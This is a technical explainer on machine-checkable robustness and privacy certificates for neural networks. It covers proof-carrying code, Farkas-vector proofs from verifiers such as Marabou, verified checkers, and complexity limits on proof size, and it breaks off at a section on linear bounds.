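# Robustness and privacy certificates for neural networks that an outside party can check by machine

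## What it means to ship a proof with a model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using example data. The network's provider, the company or person who trains and ships it, often makes promises about it, such as that small changes to an input will not change the answer, or that the training protected the privacy of the people whose records were in the data. A certificate is evidence shipped with the network that lets an outside party check such a promise without trusting the provider. A program called the checker reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it.

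Promises of robustness and privacy are both hard to judge from outside. Komendantskaya (2025) recounts in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that even the most accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see, and nobody has fully fixed this. For privacy, NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Without common standards, a buyer has little basis for judging that claim. NIST responded with *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), which is written for people who have to evaluate such claims. A certificate is more ambitious because a machine does the evaluation.

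### Proof-carrying code

The idea of shipping a proof with a program comes from operating systems. Applications run faster if they can install small programs inside the kernel, the core of the system. But code in the kernel can read or overwrite anything, so the kernel must verify that an untrusted program is harmless before running it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the program's supplier provide a proof of this, and called the combination proof-carrying code.

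The party that will run the code, the consumer, first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, rules for proving such formulas, and a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees when the program starts. The procedure works backwards from the program's last instruction. It adds a requirement that the address be readable at every memory read and writable at every write. At every branch, it keeps each path's requirements under the condition that leads to that path. The result is a single formula which, if true, means the program cannot break the policy.

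The producer, who wrote the program, proves the formula and ships the proof in the same file as the code. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received, rather than trusting the producer's version, and runs a small program to check that the proof is a proof of exactly that formula. If it is, the consumer can run the code as often as it likes with no further checks.

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each process, and a process may write to its data word only if its tag is not zero. A seven-instruction program adds one to the data word when the tag allows it. For the program's formula to hold, both words must be readable, and the data word must be writable if the tag is not zero. The precondition guarantees exactly these permissions. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

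Their main experiment used packet filters, small programs that check whether each incoming network packet should go to an application. The policy let a filter read the packet and a little scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forwards, which ensured that it would finish. They wrote four filters in hand-tuned assembly language and checked them on a 175 MHz workstation. The file sizes below include the code, the proof and a symbol table.

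| What the filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proof was about three times as large as the code. When the authors' theorem prover needed no human help, it found the proof in 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking took. The checker was about five pages of C. Because the filters had no run-time checks, they ran about ten times faster than filters in the standard interpreter of the day. After 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the authors' network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check.

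These programs are tiny and have no loops, though. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariant (a statement that stays true on every pass) by hand. They also warn that a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the program, most likely where the program has a long run of conditionals and no loops. This didn't happen with their filters, but it could with a neural network, which has that structure.

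### What the consumer still has to trust

The consumer is protected even if the producer is careless or malicious. If somebody changes the code in transit, the formula that the consumer computes almost certainly changes too, and the old proof no longer fits. If somebody changes the proof, it either stops being valid or proves some other formula. If somebody changes both and the check still passes, the new code also obeys the policy, which is all the consumer wanted to know. A digital signature shows only who sent the code, and as Necula and Lee point out, people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

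All this depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker may still reject true claims, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. More broadly, it all depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for acceptance to guarantee that a claim is true. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) lists only two things in the trusted base, the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of the safety policy.

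The safety policy contained a lot that had to be trusted. Appel (2001) noted in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the program that generates the formula had 23,000 lines of C in one implementation. A bug in that program means that everyone proves and checks the wrong formula. The policy also contained rules about data types, for instance that if an address holds a pair of values, then that address and the next one are readable. Only people had checked the proofs of those rules.

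In *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (2000), Appel and Felty had already shown a way to remove this material from the trusted base. They define each machine instruction in ordinary logic, build notions like "pair" from first principles, and leave the producer to prove the rules about them as lemmas. This approach, called foundational proof-carrying code, has no formula generator because the producer proves a theorem directly about the machine, namely that the program never reaches a state with no legal next step. If the producer gets a lemma wrong, the only consequence is that the proof fails to check.

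Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, got the trusted base down to 2,668 lines, against 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system and 50,000 to 200,000 for Java virtual machines. Line counts are a crude measure. Still, they cite a finding of about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early Java-enabled browsers, and at that rate the earlier proof-carrying system would have a dozen such bugs and theirs about one. (For a modern comparison, van Doorn (2025) tentatively puts independent checkers for Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, at 6,000 to 8,000 lines.)

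Only 803 of the 2,668 lines are the checking program. The other 1,865 define safety, and more than half of those describe the processor's instructions. These lines must also be correct, since "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem".

With a smaller trusted base, the producer has to send far more detailed proofs. In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula defends the bigger checker because it requires less work from the producer and has handled very large programs, although it is somewhat less trustworthy.

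### The four parts of a certificate

According to the same chapter, the host must establish that the explanation is acceptable, that it concerns the policy the host wants to enforce, and that it matches the actual code. For a neural network, the corresponding certificate has four parts: an exact statement, the model it describes, the evidence, and the checker.

The statement has to specify which inputs it covers and which arithmetic the network uses. *Spec2Weights* (2026), a method for certifying small networks that a language model writes from a specification, puts both into the certificate because such a network fails silently outside its stated domain. In Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code, the consumer writes the policy, but a model's provider may well write both the statement and the proof. The provider can then choose a statement that is true but worthless, such as that the network's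 answer stays the same when its input doesn't change, which holds for every network. Someone on the receiving side therefore has to read the statement, even if a machine checks everything else.

Certificates with similar names can cover very different things, as two recent systems show. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies simplified stand-ins for single blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and records how closely each stand-in matches the original block on given data. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes the model's output as given and certifies the computation that follows. Neither gives a buyer a guarantee about how the whole model behaves on unseen inputs.

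The evidence must also apply to the weights that the buyer will use. The simplest way to ensure this is the 1996 method, in which the checker reads the weights itself and rebuilds the claim from them. If the provider keeps the weights secret, the checker needs a substitute, such as a commitment, a short cryptographic value that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them.

A large, complicated program usually produces the evidence. Komendantskaya notes that programs for proving things about networks have bugs and numerical imprecision that an attacker can exploit, and that proving a mature one correct would be close to infeasible. Checking the program's evidence avoids this problem if the checker is significantly simpler than the prover and gives strong guarantees of its own. In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu (2025) lets the solver use fast,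 inexact floating-point arithmetic internally but requires it to export its evidence as exact fractions, which a small checker verifies without rounding. Proof checkers for network verifiers already exist.

### ReLU networks and local robustness

A ReLU network passes its input, a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and replaces every negative result with zero. That last step is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and the final layer usually skips it. If $z^{(0)} = x$ is the input, a hidden layer $i$ computes

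$$s^{(i)} = W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad z^{(i)} = \max(0, s^{(i)}),$$

where the matrix $W^{(i)}$ and the vector $b^{(i)}$ hold the weights. In a classifier the final layer gives one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

For a ReLU with input $s$ and output $z$, either $s \le 0$ and $z = 0$, or $s \ge 0$ and $z = s$. Once you fix which case applies at every ReLU, the network computes a single linear formula $Ax + c$ on a flat-sided region of inputs. With $N$ ReLUs there can be up to $2^N$ combinations of cases to consider, which is the exponential growth that Necula and Lee warned about.

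For example, a toy network might have one input $x$ and two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, which add up to $|x|$. It answers "near" if $|x| < 1$ and "far" otherwise.

A network $f$ is locally robust at an input $\hat{x}$ with radius $r$ if

$$\forall x: \quad \|x - \hat{x}\| \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(\hat{x})).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is an agreed measure of distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel of an image, or the ordinary straight-line distance. (Komendantskaya uses a variant in which the output may move only by a small amount.) At $\hat{x} = 0.4$ the toy network is robust with radius 0.5, since $x$ then stays between −0.1 and 0.9. With radius 0.7 the claim is false, and $x = 1.1$ is a counterexample, an input inside the stated region on which the property fails. Any radius below 0.6 could serve as a certified radius, a distance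 within which the prediction provably stays the same. The claim covers only this $\hat{x}$, so a different input needs its own certificate.

Testing cannot establish such a claim, because the region contains far too many inputs to try. Gokavarapu instead asks whether a counterexample exists; the network is safe exactly when none does. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but no single input can confirm that none exists, so that answer needs a certificate.

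### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard definition of what it means for a computation to protect the people in its data. It concerns a randomized procedure $M$ that takes a dataset and returns an output. In machine learning, $M$ is the training procedure and the output is the finished weights. $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

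$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The idea, as Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski put it in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, is that no person's data significantly affects the probability of any outcome. How much protection this gives depends on the numbers. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 1 it can multiply the probability by 2.7, and with ε = 10 by about 22,000, at which point the guarantee on its own promises very little. The δ is a small extra allowance on top. (Papers on robustness often write ε for the radius, which has nothing to do with this ε.)

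### Why the weights settle robustness but not privacy

Local robustness is a property of a function. The weights define the function, so the weights and the statement together contain everything needed to decide the claim. For a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, a buyer could in principle solve a linear problem on every linear piece and get the answer without the provider's help. A robustness certificate saves the buyer that work.

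The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) stresses that differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, not the dataset. It is not a property of the finished weights either. Let $w$ be any set of weights that are not all zero. One training procedure ignores its data and always returns $w$, so it is perfectly private, with ε = δ = 0. Another returns $w$ if Alice's record is in the data and all zeros if it is not. Its output reveals whether her record was used, and no ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1. When Alice's record is in the data, both procedures produce the same file, so examining the file cannot show which one was used.

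Ordinary training has an ambiguity similar to the one in this contrived example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that one can swap the examples behind a training step for others that produce almost the same update. Two datasets with no records in common can then lead to the same weights, up to a small error at each step. The paper is about unlearning, where a provider claims that a model has forgotten somebody's data. It concludes that the only such claim an auditor can check is that the provider ran a particular algorithm, and compares this to the reasoning behind differential privacy.

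An auditor cannot, in general, verify that a training algorithm is private by giving the provider chosen datasets and studying the models that come back. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this by constructing a training algorithm with a hidden backdoor that a digital signature triggers. An auditor without the secret key cannot produce the signature, so the algorithm can pass every audit of this kind and still have no privacy guarantee.

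A privacy certificate therefore has to bring in something that the weights lack, namely evidence of what happened during training.

### Proofs, tests and cryptography

Evidence that a model is robust or private can be a proof that anyone can recheck, a statistical test that anyone can repeat, or a cryptographic proof that somebody carried out a computation.

A recheckable proof suits any claim that can be settled by calculation, such as the robustness of a network with known weights. A proof can also show the total (ε, δ) that the settings of a differentially private training run would give, but not that the provider used those settings.

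A statistical test draws random samples and reaches its conclusion with a stated level of confidence, so there is always some chance of error. In a privacy audit, which is one such test, the auditor randomly chooses which records to include in the training data, then tries to tell from the result which ones were included. Steinke and colleagues found how to do this with a single training run, by including or excluding many examples independently. If the guesses are accurate enough, they give a lower bound on the privacy loss, ε, so an audit can refute a claim of strong privacy but cannot confirm one. An audit can still catch implementation errors. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) lists floating-point flaws and badly managed random seeds as errors that can occur at deployment even when the privacy analysis on paper is correct. For robustness, random sampling can also support a positive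 guarantee, with a small chance that it is wrong.

Necula and Lee needed no cryptography, because a kernel can read the code it is about to run. An outside party often cannot inspect a model's weights, and almost never observes its training. A zero-knowledge proof can show that party that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to establish local robustness while the weights stay hidden. Its system produces a proof in 5 minutes and checks it in 10 seconds for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, four orders of magnitude larger than earlier approaches could handle.

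This kind of evidence is even more important for privacy. Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) observe that the public currently has to trust institutions to run private algorithms voluntarily, and that a cheating curator can answer queries more accurately than the privacy guarantee allows. Zero-knowledge proofs of training would let outsiders check that the provider added the noise it promised.

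## Proofs from exact verifiers: case splits and linear contradictions

To certify that a network is locally robust, a provider can run an exact verifier, a program that searches the whole stated region for a counterexample. Given enough time and memory, an exact verifier always settles the question, whereas faster methods sometimes stop without an answer. A counterexample is enough to show that the network is not robust, but if the search finds none, the buyer needs a proof, in the form of a tree of cases, that the search missed nothing.

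### How the search works

For a classifier, the verifier searches once per competing class for an input at which that class scores at least as high as the predicted one. It describes the network using a linear equation for each weighted sum, a lower and an upper bound on every variable, and a rule for each ReLU.

The ReLU rules are the hard part, because each one allows two cases. The verifier therefore ignores them at first and gives the equations and bounds to a linear-programming solver, a standard kind of program that either finds values satisfying a set of linear constraints or reports that there are none. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, describe what happens next in an exact verifier called Marabou:

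- If the solver finds no values, there is no counterexample, since a real one would satisfy these constraints and the ReLU rules as well.
- If the solver finds values that also obey every ReLU rule, they are a counterexample.
- If the values break a ReLU rule, Marabou picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two copies. In one copy the ReLU is active (its output equals its input), and in the other it is inactive (its output is zero). Marabou then repeats the whole procedure on each copy.

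The splits form a tree, and the claim is true if the linear constraints have no solution at any leaf. Since the tree can have exponentially many leaves, verifiers also compute tighter bounds, which often show that a ReLU can only be in one of its two cases and so needs no split.

A buyer has good reason not to rely on the verifier's result alone. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) reports that two leading verifiers have about 20,000 lines of code each, and that the field's annual competition has exposed verifiers that declared a property proven when a counterexample existed. The competition can't catch every such error, because it counts a network as robust when no entrant finds a counterexample. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building networks whose robustness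 they could prove mathematically. Testing five leading verifiers on these networks exposed an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances.

If the verifier saves its tree, a much simpler program can check the result by confirming that the splits cover every case and that each leaf is impossible.

### Farkas' lemma

A leaf contains only linear constraints, which one can write as $Av \le b$, where $v$ lists the unknowns. (An equation counts as two inequalities.) Farkas' lemma says that such a system has no solution exactly when there is a vector $\lambda$ of multipliers, one for each inequality, with

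$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^{\top} A = 0, \qquad \lambda^{\top} b < 0.$$

This is the leaf's Farkas vector, and it proves the leaf impossible. If some $v$ satisfied all the inequalities, multiplying each one by its non-negative entry in $\lambda$ and adding them up would give another true inequality, $\lambda^{\top} A v \le \lambda^{\top} b$. But the left side is zero and the right side is negative, so no such $v$ exists.

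The checker only confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the unknowns cancel, and that the right-hand side adds up to less than zero, so it does no searching. The lemma's other half, which says that every impossible system has such a vector, matters only to the provider, who has to supply one. The linear-programming solver can construct the vector while establishing that the leaf has no solution, so the provider doesn't need a separate search.

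### A complete example

Take the toy network from the previous section, with input $x$ and output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The claim is that $y < 1.5$ for every $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. A counterexample would have $y \ge 1.5$.

The two ReLUs output $a$ and $b$, so $y = a + b$. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1 because the ReLUs' inputs never exceed 1. Without the ReLU rules, the solver can pick $x = 0$ and $a = b = 1$, which gives $y = 2$. The real network outputs 0 at $x = 0$, so these values aren't a counterexample, and the verifier splits on the first ReLU.

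**Active, $x \ge 0$.** Here $a = x$. The second ReLU's input, $-x$, is at most zero, so $b = 0$ and $y = x$. A counterexample would have to satisfy

$$x \le 1, \qquad -x \le -1.5.$$

With multipliers $(1, 1)$ the two lines add up to $0 \le -0.5$.

**Inactive, $x \le 0$.** Here $a = 0$ and $b = -x$, so $y = -x$. A counterexample would have to satisfy

$$-x \le 1, \qquad x \le -1.5.$$

The multipliers $(1, 1)$ again give $0 \le -0.5$.

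The two cases cover every $x$ (both include zero, which does not affect the proof), so the claim is true. The certificate consists of one split and four multipliers.

Suppose the provider claims instead that $y < 0.9$, which is false at $x = 0.95$. The second inequality of the active leaf becomes $-x \le -0.9$, and the sum is $0 \le 0.1$, which is not a contradiction. Other multipliers don't help, because $x$ cancels only if the two multipliers are equal. The checker rejects the certificate.

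The checker must verify that the proof includes both halves of every split, as well as checking each leaf. If we change the network to $\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, the claim $y < 1.5$ becomes false, since $x = -1$ gives $y = 2$, but the active leaf still passes. If the checker didn't require both halves, a provider could get the false claim accepted by submitting only that leaf.

In the active case of the example, deriving $b = 0$ from $-x \le 0$ requires the ReLU rule as well as linear arithmetic. Without that step, $b$ could still be as large as 1, $y$ could reach 2, and the leaf would have no Farkas vector. Such a step is called a bound-tightening lemma. A proof can include the lemma, so the checker needs an extra rule, or avoid it by also splitting on the second ReLU, which makes the tree bigger.

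### Marabou's proofs

Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added proof production to Marabou in 2022, and it was the first method for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splits. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe the format. A leaf consists of equations $Av = 0$ and bounds $l \le v \le u$, and its proof is a vector $w$ with one number, of either sign, for each equation. The checker adds up the equations with these weights to get a single equation $\sum_i c_i v_i = 0$. It then works out how large the left side could possibly be within the bounds and accepts if

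$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i < 0,$$

since a sum that is always negative can't equal zero. The provider doesn't have to ship multipliers for the bounds, because the coefficients $c_i$ already determine them. In the toy example, each leaf needs a single nonzero weight: $-1$ on the equation $y - a - b = 0$, which turns it into $a + b - y = 0$. In the active case $a \le 1$, $b \le 0$ and $y \ge 1.5$, so the left side is at most $-0.5$. In the inactive case $a$ and $b$ swap roles.

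Each bound-tightening lemma has its own vector, and Marabou stores every lemma it derives in case the proof needs it, so the proofs get very large. For ACAS Xu, a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only 300 ReLUs each, the average proof had about 302,000 vectors. Of 180 queries, 57 ran out of memory at 16 GB.

Isac and colleagues found that most of the stored lemmas were unnecessary. Their method starts from a leaf's vector and finds the bounds the sum uses, which are upper bounds where $c_i$ is positive and lower bounds where it is negative. It keeps the lemmas that supplied those bounds, repeats this for each of those lemmas, and deletes the rest.

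A second step uses slack in the contradiction to drop lemmas. If the sum is $-2$ and going back to a lemma's original, looser bound would add only 1, the sum stays negative and the leaf doesn't need the lemma. In the toy example, the proof has to keep the lemma $b \le 0$, because going back to $b \le 1$ would raise the sum from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. For the weaker claim $y < 2.5$, the proof could drop both the lemma and the split.

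Across six benchmarks, the version rated best in the paper made proofs 37 to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, but solving took 7 to 20% longer. The table gives before-and-after averages for four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66 → 8.2 |
| CORA (robustness on digit images) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
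| CERSYVE (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 13.8 → 2.8 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |

Only the CORA row concerns local robustness. Its network has 1,750 ReLUs. Before minimization, checking a proof took longer than finding it. Each query covers only one of the nine wrong digits, so a full robustness certificate for one image needs nine proofs.

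Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more often. With the first step alone, none of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory, and the number of properties it proved rose from 82 to 107. In some runs, Marabou solved one query but its proof didn't pass the check, a problem that would have gone unnoticed without a checker. The suspected cause is numerical instability.

### A checker with its own correctness proof

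Marabou's own checker leaves some doubt. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), it is part of Marabou, is written in C++, and uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding could make a slightly positive sum come out negative.

Desmartin and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove properties of the same program they run. The checker uses exact arithmetic. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the equations, bounds and ReLU rules at its root have no solution.

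The proof follows the structure of the tree. At each leaf, it uses the direction of Farkas' lemma needed for soundness, which took nearly 200 lines to prove, including supporting lemmas. At each split, it shows that any solution of the parent problem also solves at least one of the two child problems. A counterexample at the root would therefore also be a counterexample at some leaf, which the leaf step rules out. The checker also confirms that each ReLU split refers to a ReLU in the problem. The group's earlier preprint, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), proved the Farkas step but left full certification of the implementation for later.

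It was tested on two small networks, one with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 that steers a robot. Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, each of which was under 5 MB.

| Average time per query (s) | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| C++ checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

The verified checker is about 8,000 times slower than the C++ one on the first network and about 900 times slower on the second. It also takes more than four times as long as finding the proof did. With Necula and Lee's packet filters, by contrast, checking was thousands of times faster than proving. At these speeds the certificate gives the buyer more confidence but saves no work. Some of the slowness should be fixable, since the authors attribute it to exact arithmetic and their use of lists, which are easy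 to reason about but slow, and they expect better data structures to help a lot.

A bigger limitation is that they switched off Marabou's bound-tightening lemmas based on ReLU rules, which Marabou needs to handle larger problems. They had written code to check these lemmas but had not yet proved it correct. The correctness theorem also starts from the equations and bounds, so the step that turns a network file into those equations remains in the trusted base.

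### Checking proofs from faster verifiers

Verifiers faster than Marabou don't produce Farkas vectors, but they all split on ReLUs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* uses this to define a common proof format, APTP (activation pattern tree proof), which records only the tree of splits. Each leaf lists ReLUs with the case chosen for each, and the proof doesn't include a reason why the leaf is impossible. The paper modifies two leading verifiers, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, to write proofs in this format.

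The proof does not include the reasons why each leaf is impossible, so the checker, APTPchecker, has to establish them. It confirms that the tree is complete, rebuilds each leaf's constraints from the network, and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. If Gurobi finds a solution at any leaf, APTPchecker does not certify the proof. The checker has about 800 lines of Python, 200 of which are there to speed it up. For instance, after showing that a leaf is impossible, it checks the parent, and if the parent is also impossible, it can skip the other child.

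The APTPchecker evaluation used 400 robustness problems from 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. Each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds for finding, writing and checking the proof. NeuralSAT with APTPchecker completed 363 problems, and Marabou with its own checker completed 70. On the eight convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, NeuralSAT completed 177 problems and Marabou completed 1. These figures compare whole pipelines, so much of the gap may come from NeuralSAT being a faster verifier than Marabou. The results still show that proof checking can handle networks far larger than those in the Imandra tests.

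The drawback is a much larger trusted base. A buyer who runs APTPchecker must trust Gurobi, a large closed-source program that calculates in floating-point arithmetic. The authors acknowledge that their correctness argument assumes the solver is right, and suggest running several solvers as a safeguard. They also used a tool that explores a program's possible paths to analyse a simplified, 100-line version of the checker, with a stand-in for Gurobi's answers. The tool found no errors on the 58 paths it covered before its time limit.

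Gurobi also has to search through cases itself when a leaf has many undecided ReLUs. NeuralSAT's proofs had 95 leaves on average, and the problems at those leaves had about 600 undecided ReLUs. αβ-CROWN's proofs had 230 leaves on average and about 410 undecided ReLUs. The checker therefore repeats part of the verifier's search, using code that produces no proof.

| Checker | What the proof contains | How it rules out a leaf | What the buyer trusts |
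|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own | Tree, lemmas, Farkas vectors | Adds up equations, with rounding | Unproved C++ code and its rounding |
| Imandra | Tree, Farkas vectors | Adds up equations exactly | Imandra itself |
| APTPchecker | Tree only | Solves the leaf again with Gurobi | 800 lines of Python and Gurobi |

All three also depend on a correct translation of the network into equations. For a buyer who distrusts the provider, the Imandra design is the strongest, but so far it works only on very small networks. Gokavarapu proposes letting a fast solver find the multipliers and then checking them as exact fractions. The buyer would then no longer have to trust Gurobi for any leaf that has a Farkas vector. A leaf with hundreds of undecided ReLUs may not have one until the provider splits it further, and the extra splits would make the proof longer.

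### Shorter proofs

Some proofs are long only because the proof format is clumsy. For example, suppose $n$ copies of the toy network run side by side, each with its own input in $[-1, 1]$, and their outputs are added. The true maximum is $n$, and the claim to prove is that the total stays below $n + 0.5$. The simple bounds used above allow a copy whose sign is undecided to contribute 2 instead of 1, so a single undecided copy is enough to prevent the contradiction. Every leaf therefore has to fix all $n$ signs, which takes $2^n$ leaves, or 1,024 for ten copies.

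A person would prove once that each copy stays at or below 1, using two cases per copy, and then add up the results, which takes 20 cases for ten copies. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes a rule that allows this kind of argument. When every branch of a split proves a bound, the rule merges the results into a lemma for the parent, with a certificate, and the rest of the proof can reuse that lemma. The paper sets out a plan for testing the method on standard benchmarks.

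Stronger inequalities can remove the need for splits. If a ReLU's input $s$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, its output is at most $(s + 1)/2$, the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. For the toy network this gives $a \le (x+1)/2$ and $b \le (1-x)/2$, which add up to $a + b \le 1$, so the proof needs one leaf instead of $2^n$. Troxell and colleagues base one of their hard test families on pairs of ReLUs with opposite inputs like these, because most verifiers that use such inequalities begin by treating each ReLU separately.

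Gokavarapu's December 2025 paper on exact certificates bounds the size of each leaf's proof by showing that an impossible system with $d$ unknowns always has a Farkas vector with at most $d + 1$ nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities there are. Multipliers scaled to add up to 1 satisfy $d + 1$ equations, one for each unknown that has to cancel and one for the total. A linear program for finding the most negative contradiction under these conditions has a solution at a corner, where there are at most as many nonzero multipliers as equations. If the network's weights are fractions, so are the multipliers.

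Each toy leaf has one unknown and two multipliers, the most this limit allows. The limit is less helpful for the CORA network, where the ReLU inputs and outputs alone make 3,500 unknowns. The result also does not limit the number of leaves, which is usually the bigger problem.

In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) try to shrink the tree by proving the claim for a smaller network. They merge neurons that have similar bounds and replace their contribution with an interval wide enough to cover every value it could take. The certificate combines a proof that the smaller network satisfies the claim with a proof that its possible outputs include everything the original can produce. If the smaller network is too crude, the method restores some detail and tries again.

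Replacing $b$ in the toy network with the interval $[0, 1]$ shows the trade-off. The output could be as high as 2, which is enough to prove $y < 2.5$ but not $y < 1.5$. Any fast verifier can do the trial runs, and only the last run has to produce a proof. The paper presents this as work in progress and leaves the evaluation for later, so it is not yet known how much shorter the proofs would be.

### True claims with no short proof

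Better formats can help with many networks, but there is strong reason to think that none will work for all of them. The argument uses two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and coNP. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check quickly, meaning that the evidence's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such evidence.

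The question "Does this network have a counterexample in this region?" is in NP, because a counterexample is evidence for a yes answer. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is NP-complete even for simple networks, so one can quickly translate every other question in NP into a question about a network. "Is this network robust in this region?" is the same question with the answers swapped, so it is in coNP, and one can quickly translate every other question in coNP into it.

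If NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, then some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any format, whether it uses trees, Farkas vectors or something not yet invented. This is because any question in coNP can be translated into a robustness claim. If every true robustness claim had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, that certificate would also prove a "yes" answer to the original question. For example, every logical formula that no assignment of true and false can satisfy would have a short proof of that fact. Every question in coNP would then be in NP, so NP would equal coNP.

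Cryptography can partly solve the problem of proof length. A cryptographic proof that the full proof is valid can be much shorter than the full proof itself, because it only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power. The provider would still have to find the full proof first.

The argument is about the worst case and doesn't show that the networks people want to certify are among the bad ones. A provider also has some control, since training can favour networks that are easy to verify. In October 2026, a machine-checked proof that Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. This leaves open whether NP equals coNP, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow to give short proofs.

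## Quick checks from output bounds and Lipschitz constants

Some robustness certificates don't need a tree of cases. To show that a score stays below 1.5, a checker can calculate a proven upper bound on the score and confirm that the bound is below 1.5. The bound can be higher than the true maximum, which makes it far easier to find. Bound propagation computes one by following the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. A Lipschitz certificate derives one from a limit on how fast the scores can change.

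Without case splits, the checking time depends on the size of the network, not on the number of ReLU combinations. But a failed check doesn't show whether the claim is false or the calculated bound was too high.

### Interval bounds

Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between known bounds, $l \le x \le u$, and the layer computes $Wx + b$. An output is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper bounds and those with negative weights are at their lower bounds. If $W^+$ holds the positive weights and $W^-$ the sizes of the negative ones, so that $W = W^+ - W^-$, the output lies between

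$$W^+ l - W^- u + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad W^+ u - W^- l + b.$$

A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so an input between $l$ and $u$ gives an output between $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$. Applying these two rules to each layer in turn gives a range for every score.

For the toy network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, these rules give $0 \le y \le 2$, which is too loose to prove the previous section's claim that $y < 1.5$. The bound is loose because the rules bound each neuron separately, without accounting for how neurons vary together, and the two ReLUs can never output 1 at the same $x$.

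### Linear bounds

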